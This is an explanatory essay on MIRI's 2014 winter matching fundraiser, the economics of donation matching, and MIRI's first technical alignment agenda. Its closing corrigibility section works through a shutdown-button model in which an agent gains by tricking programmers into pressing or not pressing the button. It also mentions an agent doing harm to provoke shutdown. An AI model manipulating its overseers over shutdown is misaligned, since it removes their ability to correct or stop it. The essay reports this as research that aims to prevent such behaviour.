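# MIRI's December 2014 fundraiser and its first technical research agenda

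## MIRI and its plans in 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran a fundraising drive called the 2014 Winter Matching Challenge in December 2014. MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. At that time it did mathematical research on how to make very capable artificial intelligence safe. The drive raised about $200,000, half from donors and half from a match by the technology investor Peter Thiel. It was MIRI's last fundraiser under Luke Muehlhauser, who had been executive director since November 2011.

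The main events around it ran over a year:

- On 11 June 2014 Muehlhauser published a plan for the months ahead, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014).
- On 1 December MIRI opened the winter drive, with a deadline of 10 January.
- On 18 December the drive reached its goal, more than three weeks early, according to MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014).
- On 23 December Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, two of MIRI's researchers, brought out "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests: A Technical Research Agenda" (the agenda, for short). The announcement was MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).
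- In March 2015 Muehlhauser reviewed the past year on MIRI's blog.
- On 1 June 2015 Soares became executive director and Muehlhauser left for a research job at the charity evaluator GiveWell, as MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015) had announced in May.

The agenda came out five days after the drive. People often reverse the order, which makes it look as if donors read the agenda and then paid for more of the same. When the drive opened, MIRI listed an overview of its technical agenda among the reports that "should be released this month", and it named finishing that overview as one use for the money. Donors in early December already had MIRI's reading guide to its research, its paper on corrigibility (an AI system is corrigible if it does not resist when its operators correct it or shut it down), and the June plan, which the launch announcement referred them to.

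Soares and Fallenstein took their definition of a superintelligence from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom: a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". They called such a system aligned if it reliably pursues goals that are good for people, and alignment is the work of making it so. The worry is that a powerful system will pursue the goal its designers wrote down, which may differ from the goal they had in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, liked the example of an AI that maximises the number of smiling faces instead of human happiness and ends up covering the universe with them. MIRI (2014) included the example in a summary of a discussion with outside critics, two of whom found that kind of failure implausible. MIRI's older name for alignment was Friendly AI research, and Muehlhauser still used it in the June plan.

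### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to think that such an AI would not necessarily share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem.

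Research was only part of MIRI's work. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on human reasoning, known as the Sequences, and in 2009 used them to start the community blog LessWrong. Thiel's support goes back to the same period. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a drive from December 2005 to February 2006 in which Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, the same cap as in the 2014 offer.

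### Karnofsky's criticism

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* made three objections to the institute's case and a separate set of complaints about the organisation.

Karnofsky's first objection was that even if the institute built a superintelligence, wrote a formal argument that the system's goals were safe, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument, the chance of a catastrophic outcome would still be above 90%. The proof might contain an error, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the system might have a faulty model of the world. By the institute's own reasoning, any one of these could be fatal, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment first. Karnofsky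 admitted he had no tight argument for the figure.

Karnofsky next distinguished tools from agents. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide what to do with it. Both tools and agents calculate the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool prints a summary of the calculation for a person to read. Programmers can nearly always separate calculating an action from carrying it out, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to arrive as a tool by default. A strong enough tool could help people solve the safety problem and make earlier theory pointless. Karnofsky was most bothered that the institute had published almost nothing on why AI would have to be an agent.

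The remaining objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen together, above all a sudden jump to general AI. If specialised software transformed the world first, theory written beforehand would probably be irrelevant. Karnofsky compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. This objection is arguably the most damaging of the three for someone deciding whether to fund foundational mathematics, because it applies even if the mathematics is correct.

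Karnofsky thought the institute published few papers for the size of its staff, lacked clear measures by which it could fail, and had staff who seemed busier with blog posts and rationality training than with AI theory. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. Some supporters argued that the stakes justified donating even if the chance of success was tiny. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that the institute's most prominent people did too. He advised donors who cared about the cause to hold their money back, for instance in a fund earmarked for reducing risks of human extinction.

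Supporters had cited Thiel as an impressive backer, but Karnofsky had found no public statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views. He guessed that Thiel might have been attracted by the Summit, or by ambitious technology in general. By December 2014 Thiel was still giving even though MIRI no longer owned the Summit, which made the Summit a somewhat less likely explanation. His continued giving is still weaker evidence of his motives than a stated reason would be.

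Muehlhauser, six months into the job, read the post in draft and largely conceded its criticisms. Muehlhauser wrote that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong in ways that the institute had never clearly explained in writing, and added in a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that comprehensive changes were already under way. Karnofsky counted the concession in the institute's favour. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), which came too late for the winter drive, lists the risks of advanced AI first.

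### The turn to mathematics

Within a year, the institute had dropped most of the activities that Karnofsky considered irrelevant. Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit in December 2012. A new nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), took over rationality training. In its December appeal to donors, *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), the institute described the previous twelve years as mostly movement-building and declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research."

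The sale also led the institute to change its name. Singularity University wanted to avoid confusion between the two brands, so the institute agreed to give up its own and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that it had deliberately chosen a bland name because researchers had said in its market research that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan-sounding one.

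Muehlhauser set out the new direction in April 2013, after three months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. MIRI would do less public outreach and focus its research on the mathematics of Friendly AI. The strategy post by MIRI (2013) divides the open questions of Friendly AI into philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody yet knows how to state precisely, and maths problems, which can be written down and given to a mathematician. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophy problems into maths problems over time. Muehlhauser had several reasons for starting with the maths. Good work on strategy or philosophy was hard to buy, because few people could do it. MIRI had an advantage on the technical side, where Yudkowsky had done more than anyone. And a mathematician could take up a well-stated problem without first accepting MIRI's views about the future.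 As evidence for this last point, Muehlhauser noted that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, had commented on a draft result within hours of its posting on MIRI's blog. This shows that a famous mathematician would look at the work, but not that he would join it.

The approach was cheap at first. Muehlhauser put the cost of a small research workshop at about $5,000, and he preferred to find out which ways of working produced results before hiring. At the start of 2014 MIRI had one full-time technical researcher. Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote the agenda, joined in April, about eight months before it appeared.

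Karnofsky, not yet persuaded, met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in October 2013. Also present were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there and now head of the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) published the following January, Muehlhauser further explains the change of course by saying that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers than strategy did, and that some strategic insights would come only from trying to design safe systems. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best mix of skills for the job, and thought methods based on logic were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Karnofsky, as he had in 2012, expected that many of the hardest problems would be easier to solve later, with better AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that by then there might not be enough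 time.

They also disagreed about how to bring academics in, which bears on the agenda. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, since academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before it could hand it to anyone else. If Steinhardt and Amodei were right, a readable overview was overdue and would not take much work, whereas if Yudkowsky was right, most of the work was in the research that had to come before it.

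### Outreach left to others

MIRI could give up outreach because other groups had taken it on. These were the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group at Oxford; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge; and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had ties to MIT. In 2013 MIRI had acknowledged that it could not match the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge. Looking back in March 2015, Muehlhauser described a division of labour in which MIRI defined open problems and made technical progress on them, while FHI, CSER, FLI and others dealt with the public, grantmakers and policymakers. In a footnote to its review, MIRI conceded that the division was not strict, since FHI produced some technical work in 2014 and MIRI did some outreach.

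Bostrom's book "Superintelligence" came out in July 2014, three weeks after the June plan. Within a month the entrepreneur Elon Musk had read it and warned that "we need to be super careful" with AI, according to Newcomb's ABC News report *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). CSER noted in *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) that media outlets were naming FHI and CSER as research centres on the subject, which fit the division of labour rather well. Brundage complained in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas were widespread.

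Bostrom's book mostly shortened the argument MIRI had to make. Muehlhauser called it the best available summary of the problem MIRI existed to solve, and wrote that public outreach on MIRI's concerns had grown massively in 2014, mostly through other people's efforts. MIRI contributed by hosting a talk by Bostrom at Berkeley and running an online reading group on the book. Donors in December could get the case for worrying about superintelligence from the book, which Oxford University Press had published. MIRI still had to show that it was a good place to send the money, a separate question that Karnofsky had pressed in 2012.

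### The mid-2014 plan

In the June plan, Muehlhauser judged that MIRI's year-long test of its new focus had worked and that it was time to scale up. His goals for the next six to twelve months were to produce more Friendly AI research, recruit more researchers, and raise a lot of money for both.

Part of MIRI's case for scaling was that AI researchers now accepted that the problem looked important and had begun asking which technical questions they and their students could work on. Muehlhauser credited this interest to outreach by FHI, CSER and FLI, and to conversations that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, had been having at conferences. MIRI was already developing an agenda of such questions and planned to publish an overview.

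This evidence is second-hand, and Muehlhauser did not name any of the researchers who were asking. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (GiveWell, 2014) offers some outside support, giving the lack of a technical framework as the key obstacle to research on AI risk. But Russell was one of the people through whom the demand had reached MIRI, so the two accounts are not fully independent. He also had a different remedy in mind. About a dozen researchers would hold a retreat of one or two weeks, then spend a few years publishing a framework and getting some useful results, and only then approach government science funders. GiveWell's notes do not mention MIRI, though this may mean little because GiveWell already knew MIRI well. The notes support the need for an agenda but leave open who should write it.

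MIRI based its plans for research and recruiting on what had gone wrong at its workshops. Newcomers had found it hard to contribute, so new workshops would be mostly for people who had followed the research for a long time, and newcomers would get tutorials in various cities. The recruiting plans also included an overview of the agenda to introduce potential researchers to the work, and MIRIx, a programme that paid for independently run local groups to study MIRI's problems. They included a book edition of the Sequences as well, since the people who had contributed most had usually read them. Muehlhauser also suggested cash prizes and advertisements in mathematics and computing journals. Where finding future staff conflicted with building a wider field, MIRI would favour finding staff, reasoning that it was then the only place offering full-time jobs in Friendly AI research.

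Muehlhauser set a "stretch" fundraising goal of $1.7 million for 2014. He did not expect much from companies, because the work had little near-term commercial use, or from grants, which he thought would take a couple of years of preparation. A one-day online giving event in May brought in about $171,000, including prizes and matching funds. Most of the rest would have to come from individual donors through MIRI's annual summer and winter drives. The winter drive could supply about $200,000, roughly an eighth of the target.

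## How the matching offer worked and what it raised

Thiel offered to match, dollar for dollar, what other people gave to MIRI between 1 December 2014 and 10 January 2015, up to $100,000. MIRI counted six months of a new monthly pledge towards the total, as well as any money that a donor's employer added under a company matching scheme, so some of the money could arrive after the deadline. A $500 gift that an employer matched with another $500 could bring in $1,000 from Thiel.

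In a footnote to the launch announcement, MIRI said that Thiel had pledged $150,000 unconditionally and another $100,000 only if MIRI raised matching funds from others. This split was MIRI's main reason for setting a lower target than the winter before, when Thiel had offered $250,000 in matching funds. MIRI had also done much more of its fundraising before December than it had in 2013.

When the drive reached its cap on 18 December, MIRI thanked "75+ donors". In *January 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) thanked more than 80, and the final counter on the announcement showed 83. With 83 donors, the average gift was about $1,200, although a few large gifts may account for much of the total.

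### How the drive compares with MIRI's others

| Drive | Match | Donors | Raised, including match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2013 | Thiel, up to $250,000; 1:1, or 3:1 for new large donors | – | $333,000 to $400,000 (estimate) | Cap reached three weeks early |
| SV Gives, 6 May 2014 | Prizes and matches from outside funders | – | About $175,000 | One-day event |
| Summer 2014 | Three donors, 1:1 up to $200,000 | 116 | Just over $400,000 | Cap reached on the last day |
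| Winter 2014 | Thiel, 1:1 up to $100,000 | 83 | Just over $200,000 | Cap reached over three weeks early |
| Summer 2015 | None | 263 | $631,957 | Passed two of five targets |

The winter 2013 total is an estimate because MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) gives no figure. Thiel paid three dollars for each dollar from anyone who had previously given MIRI less than $5,000 in total and now gave at least that much. Ten people qualified. If each gave exactly $5,000, Thiel owed $150,000 on their gifts. That left $100,000 of his $250,000 cap to match everyone else at one to one, for a total of $400,000. Larger gifts from the ten would have used up the cap sooner and lowered the total, to as little as $333,000 if all the matching was at three to one. A higher matching ratio can therefore reduce what a charity raises, because fewer dollars from other donors exhaust the matcher's money.

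MIRI credited the three-to-one offer with the early finish. It would probably have received some of the donations later anyway. One commenter on the announcement by MIRI (2013) reported borrowing from their expected future donations to MIRI to give $5,000 while the offer lasted.

SV Gives, short for Silicon Valley Gives, was the May giving event, open to Bay Area charities. Every hour, the charity with the most individual donors won $2,000. The minimum gift was $10 and one person could give repeatedly, so MIRI asked its supporters abroad to cover the hours when North Americans were asleep. By one supporter's count that day, in *MIRI Donation Collaboration Station Redux*, MIRI won 21 of the 24 hourly prizes. MIRI later estimated that it raised about $175,000 that day, slightly above its June figure, and that about $63,000 of this was prizes and matching funds from people who would not normally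 have given to it. A small gift could clearly bring in outside money here, since another charity would otherwise have won the prize.

Edwin Evans, Rick Schwall and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provided matching money for MIRI's summer 2014 drive (MIRI, 2014). Donors completed that drive on its closing day (MIRI, *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!*, 2014). The summer 2013 drive was even closer. MIRI was $555 short with a few hours to go when one donor gave exactly $555, bringing the total to $400,000 (MIRI, *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!*, 2013). The winter 2012 drive also met its goal, with $115,000 from donors and $230,000 in all (MIRI, *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!*, 2013).

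### The winter drive within the year's income

MIRI raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014. The winter drive supplied about 16% of this, or about 8% without the match. The summer drive brought in about $400,000, SV Gives about $175,000, and Thiel's unconditional gift $150,000. The cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb gave about $105,000, and other gifts came to a little over $200,000. Thiel's two payments made up a fifth of MIRI's contributions, two and a half times what the 83 winter donors gave.

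The year's total was about 73% of the $1.7 million stretch target, though the comparison is rough because the target covered March 2014 to March 2015. In MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser acknowledged a substantial chance of missing it. In March 2015, he wrote that MIRI fell far short because it had decided, soon after setting the goal, to concentrate on recruiting instead, and that he still thought this was the right choice. His explanation doesn't quite fit the June plan, which listed raising a lot of money as one of its three goals.

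### What a $1,000 gift on 5 December added

MIRI invited donors to "double your impact". Whether Thiel's match doubled a $1,000 gift made on 5 December, for example, depends on how much other people would have given by 10 January and what Thiel would have done with any matching funds left unused.

- **The cap would otherwise have been missed.** Suppose other donors would have given $80,000, and Thiel would have kept the remaining $20,000. The extra gift raises his payment from $80,000 to $81,000, so MIRI ends up with $2,000 more.
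- **Other donors would have reached the cap anyway.** Thiel pays $100,000 with or without this gift. MIRI ends up with $1,000 more, and the drive finishes a little sooner.
- **Thiel would have paid the full $100,000 regardless.** MIRI again ends up with $1,000 more, even if the drive would have fallen short.

One formula covers all of these. Let D be what other donors would have given by the deadline, and let w be the share of any unmatched money that Thiel would have withheld, from 0 to 1. Then, in dollars:

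extra money for MIRI = 1,000 + w × [min(100,000, D + 1,000) − min(100,000, D)]

The part in square brackets is $1,000 if D is $99,000 or less and zero if D is $100,000 or more. If a donor saw a 20% chance that the drive would fall at least $1,000 short without the gift, and a 50% chance that Thiel would then keep the unmatched money, they should have expected the match to add 0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $100.

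On 5 December it would have been reasonable to guess that the drive had a 20% chance of falling short. Donors had filled all four of MIRI's summer and winter matches since December 2012, but two of those drives had gone to the last day. In hindsight the chance looks much smaller, because the drive filled with more than three weeks left. Somebody else would have had plenty of time to supply a missing $1,000, so the match most likely added nothing to this gift.

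MIRI could have gained less than $1,000. When the winter 2013 drive filled up, MIRI told supporters choosing between it and CFAR to give to CFAR, and at least one regular MIRI donor did. If the same happened in 2014, an early gift to MIRI would have replaced a later one, and some of the benefit would have gone to whichever charity the later donor chose instead.

It is harder to say what Thiel would have done if donors had fallen short. He gave MIRI $250,000 in the year to February 2014, which was the cap on the winter 2013 match, and $250,000 again in 2014, when only $100,000 was conditional. The equal totals suggest that he settled on an annual sum and then chose how to present it, but two years is little evidence, and donors met his condition both times. Any money he withheld might also have gone to other good causes. *The counterfactual validity of donation matching* points out that a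 matcher may otherwise fund something the donor values about as much, in which case the match moves money between charities without doing much extra good.

### The doubts about matching, and MIRI's change of format

Karnofsky had raised the general problem in 2011, in GiveWell's *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving*. GiveWell knew donors who would have given six-figure sums anyway and would readily have let it describe their gifts as matches. GiveWell called this illusory matching, guessed that it was the norm, and refused to offer it.

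Karnofsky acknowledged that a match could be genuine and named two kinds. In coordination matching, a funder wants a project to go ahead only if others cover the rest of its cost. In influence matching, a funder holds money back to steer other people's giving. He advised donors to ignore influence matching too, since rewarding it encourages funders to attach conditions to gifts they would otherwise make freely. In a comment on the post, a man who had helped fund a Singularity Institute match said he would spend any unmatched part of his share on a party. That made his offer genuine, but GiveWell replied that it sounded like extortion.

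In 2020 GiveWell said it would start running matches regularly, though its reasoning about them had not changed. It planned to check each matcher's giving history, accept only money that the matcher would not otherwise have given, and return or decline any matching money left unused. By that standard, a donor in December 2014 would have wanted to know what Thiel planned to do with any unmatched money. MIRI said in its announcement that the $100,000 was conditional but did not describe his plans for the unmatched part.

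Ben Kuhn, a writer on effective altruism (a movement to find the ways of giving that do the most good), asked whether matching raises money at all. He found seven field studies and had significant concerns about all but two. The economists Dean Karlan and John List had written to 50,000 past donors to a liberal political group in the United States, offering some no match and others a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar given. A match raised the share of people who gave by about 22%, but the higher ratios made no clear difference. Kuhn estimated the overall effect of matching at around 20%, with high uncertainty, and recommended looking for other ways to use large gifts.

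If the match raised donations to MIRI by 20%, the donors who gave $100,000 in December 2014 would have given about $83,000 without it. Kuhn himself warned against applying the 20% figure too confidently to other fundraisers. Most of the studies used impersonal mailings, whereas many matches spread by word of mouth, as MIRI's partly did.

Soares dropped the match on 1 July 2015, a month after taking over from Muehlhauser. In MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, he acknowledged that matched drives had worked well for MIRI and that their deadlines created urgency. But he cited GiveWell's and Kuhn's doubts, and wrote that most of MIRI's large donors were happy to give with or without a match. He also thought that a match drew attention to the dealings between small and large donors and away from the projects the money could pay for.

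His general remark about large donors makes it more likely that matching in MIRI's past drives was illusory, but it does not show what Thiel would have done in December 2014.

Instead of a match, the summer 2015 drive had five targets, from $250,000 to $6 million, and MIRI described what it would do at each level. Soares (2015) told readers that donors who would normally have supplied matching funds were giving to the drive directly, which supports his claim, though he did not name them. The drive raised $631,957, the most in MIRI's history and over 50% more than the matched drive of the previous summer. Dropping the match may have helped, but it should not get credit for the whole increase, because AI safety had also become far more prominent in the meantime. MIRI later used matching again, and reported reaching a $300,000 cap in a matching challenge in December 2017 (MIRI, 2017).

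### What experiments show about matches and lead gifts

*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest pooling of experiments, combining 137 estimates from 26 papers, but it came after all of these decisions. In its July 2026 revision, the elasticity of giving under a match is −2.44. Because of what it measures, this figure is weaker support for matching than it first appears.

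The price of giving is what a donor pays to get one dollar to the charity, which is a dollar without a match and 50 cents with a one-to-one match. The elasticity is the proportional change in donations divided by the proportional change in price, and the donations behind the −2.44 include the matcher's money. If people ignore a one-to-one match and give what they would have given anyway, the charity's income still doubles, a rise of 100%, while the price falls by 50%. The elasticity is then 1 ÷ (−0.5) = −2, so a value of −2 means the match had no effect on how much donors gave.

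At −2.44, the charity receives 122% more, and donors' own gifts rise by about 11%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.2 to −1.7, which corresponds to donors giving between about 30% more and about 8% less. Clochard and colleagues also analysed what donors themselves paid, and those estimates imply a rise of about 18%, close to Kuhn's figure. The true effect may be smaller, because they found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with weak results were less likely to be published. They also left out matches that apply only above a threshold, so their average is of little use for judging the three-to-one offer of 2013 and is more relevant to the plain one-to-one match of 2014.

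None of this settles whether a match is the best use of a large donor's money. The alternative is a lead gift, which a charity announces at the start and does not make conditional on what others give. *Comparing Charitable Fundraising Schemes* (Huck, Rasul and Shephard, 2015) compares the two using a 2006 experiment in which the Bavarian State Opera wrote to 25,000 of its ticket buyers to ask for money for a children's project. Some letters did not mention a large donor. Others announced that a donor had given €60,000, or that a donor would match every gift one to one up to €60,000. The analysis includes about 3,700 to 3,800 recipients of each of these versions.

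People whose letters didn't mention a large donor gave €10,550 in total. Those told about the lead gift gave €17,416, and those offered the match gave €14,310, not counting the matching money. Mentioning the lead gift raised the average gift from €74 to €132 but did not bring in more donors. Its advantage over an ordinary appeal is statistically solid, but its advantage over the match is less certain. Huck and colleagues found that the average gift differed significantly between the two, but the average amount raised per letter did not.

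In *Matched Fundraising*, Huck and Rasul (2010) concluded from the same mailing that a charity free to use a large gift as it likes should simply announce it, but that if the donor insists on a match, the charity does better to accept than to refuse. Poorer donors are an exception. In *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck reports that matching raised giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, which he attributes to poor donors' greater sensitivity to price. MIRI's winter donors gave about $1,200 on average, so they were probably more like the opera-goers.

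Thiel offered $150,000 as a lead gift and $100,000 as a match. MIRI opened its announcement with the match and mentioned the lead gift only in a footnote. The opera results suggest that MIRI should at least have put the lead gift in the main text, which would have required no change to Thiel's terms. Whether MIRI should also have asked him to drop the matching condition on the other $100,000 depends on whether he would have agreed.

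## The research agenda that donors were helping to fund

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) divided the problem of building a safe superintelligence into three challenges. Designers must build an agent (a system that chooses actions to achieve goals) that reliably pursues whatever goals they give it. They must make the agent tolerate their mistakes, since the first version will certainly contain some. They must also give it beneficial goals.

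The agenda covers six research topics. World models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter successors fall under the reliability challenge, where Soares and Fallenstein saw the most questions that researchers could already work on. Corrigibility falls under error tolerance, and value learning falls under beneficial goals. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists a supporting paper for each topic, along with an annotated bibliography. Some of these papers came out after the agenda, including the one on logical uncertainty, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced on 9 January, the day before the winter drive's original deadline.

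Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing alone could show that an agent was reliable. They cited an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a form of trial and error modelled on evolution, to design an oscillator. One design used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this design.

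### World models

Research on realistic world models concerns how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. The standard ideal of learning comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described a predictor that receives an environment's output one bit at a time. It starts with every computer program as a hypothesis and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2^−n, so simpler explanations count for more. After each bit, it discards the programs that would have produced something else and predicts the next bit from the weights of those that remain.

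This predictor needs unlimited computing power and sits outside the world it predicts. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) showed that simply limiting its computing power makes it assign zero probability to its own existence. If the predictor considers only programs that take at most t steps to produce each bit, running all of them takes it more than t steps. Any world that contains the predictor therefore also takes more than t steps, so the predictor has ruled it out.

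Specifying an agent's goal is also difficult. An agent rewarded for seeing smiling faces through a camera can put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens. Designers therefore have to define goals in terms of what happens in the world, which makes even a simple goal hard to state. Soares gave the example of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, which may rest on quantum mechanics or on undiscovered physics. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later surveyed the wider set of problems that arise when an agent is part of its environment.

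### Decision theory and the game against a copy

Decision theory studies which of the available actions is best. The usual method is to work out what would happen after each action and choose the one with the best expected result. This is awkward for a deterministic computer program, which will only ever take one action, because the method requires describing what the world would be like if the program did something it will not do.

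Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, used the prisoner's dilemma to show where the standard answer fails. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Here the players are identical programs, and each knows this. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

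Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, counts only what an action causes. Neither player's choice causes the other's, so the theory treats the probability that the copy cooperates as a fixed number p, whichever action the agent is considering:

- Cooperating is worth 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p.
- Defecting is worth 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

Defecting comes out ahead by 1 whatever p is. The copy goes through the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1.

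Soares and Fallenstein objected that the agent cannot hold the copy's choice constant while changing its own, because the two programs are identical and always do the same thing. If the agent cooperates, p is 1 and it gets 2. If it defects, p is 0 and it gets 1. Payoffs of 3 and 0 are impossible.

Cooperating can still be the better choice when the match is imperfect. If the other player makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein thought an AI could be in this position with its own programmers, who might know it well enough to predict it with 90% accuracy.

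Many decision theorists nevertheless defend defection, because whatever the copy does, a player gets 1 more by defecting. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss another defence, in which causal theorists say that an equivalent problem simply rewards irrationality. One could also invent a problem that rewards people for always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that would not make alphabetical order a good rule for choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that the alphabet problem rewards people for how they decide, whereas in the disputed problems the payoff depends only on what they choose or what others predict they will choose.

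A more persuasive argument against the causal theory uses the theory's own standard. Under the theory, an agent that is about to be copied should rewrite its program to cooperate, because the change will also appear in the copy. Once the copy exists, the agent should defect, even though its preferences haven't changed. A programmer has to write the rule in advance, and so has a reason to reject the causal rule even if causal theorists are right about what to do once the game has begun.

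One possible repair is to treat the agent's choice as evidence about the other player's, as the calculation with 90% does. Evidential decision theory does this in every case, but Soares and Fallenstein rejected that theory too. In their counterexample, an AI investor will lose $150 million if a company it has invested in has a scandal. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly. The researcher asks the AI for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. Once the AI gets the request, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, so the AI wastes $100 million.

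Soares and Fallenstein preferred Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. Part of the idea is that the agent asks what would follow if its algorithm gave a particular output everywhere it runs. This gives the right answer in the game against a copy. But nobody could say in general which other programs count as running the same algorithm. Another program might be written in a different programming language, or match the agent's choices only 98% of the time.

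### Logical uncertainty and smarter successors

To predict another program, an agent has to deal with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not had time to work out. The agenda illustrates this with a box that contains a complicated chain-reaction machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can describe someone who does not know which machine is in the box. But it assumes that anyone who does know the machine also knows where the ball will come out, which isn't true of real reasoners if the machine is complicated enough.

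One concrete problem is what probability to give a mathematical statement before anyone has proved or refuted it. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined a set of starting probabilities with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computer program could approximate it.

Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is about how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably build a system that then created or became a superintelligence, so much would depend on that system's judgement. The system could not check everything its successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It would need a general argument for trusting its successor, such as "my reasoning is sound, and my successor reasons as I do, so its reasoning is sound too."

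An agent that accepts only formal proofs cannot use this argument. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot prove that a successor using the same system is free of contradictions. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that real agents would rely more on probabilities than on proofs, but noted that many of the same obstacles had appeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

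### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Most goals give an agent a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can usually achieve more if it keeps running. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a simple case in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They looked for a goal that would meet five conditions:

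- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent the press.
- It has no reason to cause the press.
- Any other agents it builds obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, later described the shutdown problem as more of an engineering problem than a philosophical one.

An obvious design is to reward the agent for its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and to give it a fixed reward s for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose that finishing its normal work is worth 10 and that there is a 50% chance of a press. For a cost of 1, the agent can trick the programmers into pressing the button or into leaving it alone. Its options are then worth:

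- 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × s = 5 + s/2 if it does not interfere
- 10 − 1 = 9 if it prevents the press
- s − 1 if it causes the press

An agent with an ordinary goal gets no reward for shutdown (s = 0), so it gets 9 by preventing the button press and only 5 by not interfering. Preventing the press remains its best option until s reaches 8, and causing the press becomes its best option once s is above 12. Between 8 and 12 it does best by not interfering, but this safe range shrinks as the agent gets better at manipulation and loses less utility by using it. If the agent loses no utility by manipulating, only s = 10 removes the incentive to interfere.

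An agent that wants the reward for shutdown but cannot reach the button might do something harmful to make the programmers press it. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) argues that this problem is less serious than it seems, and that an AI with access to its own off-button would just press it.

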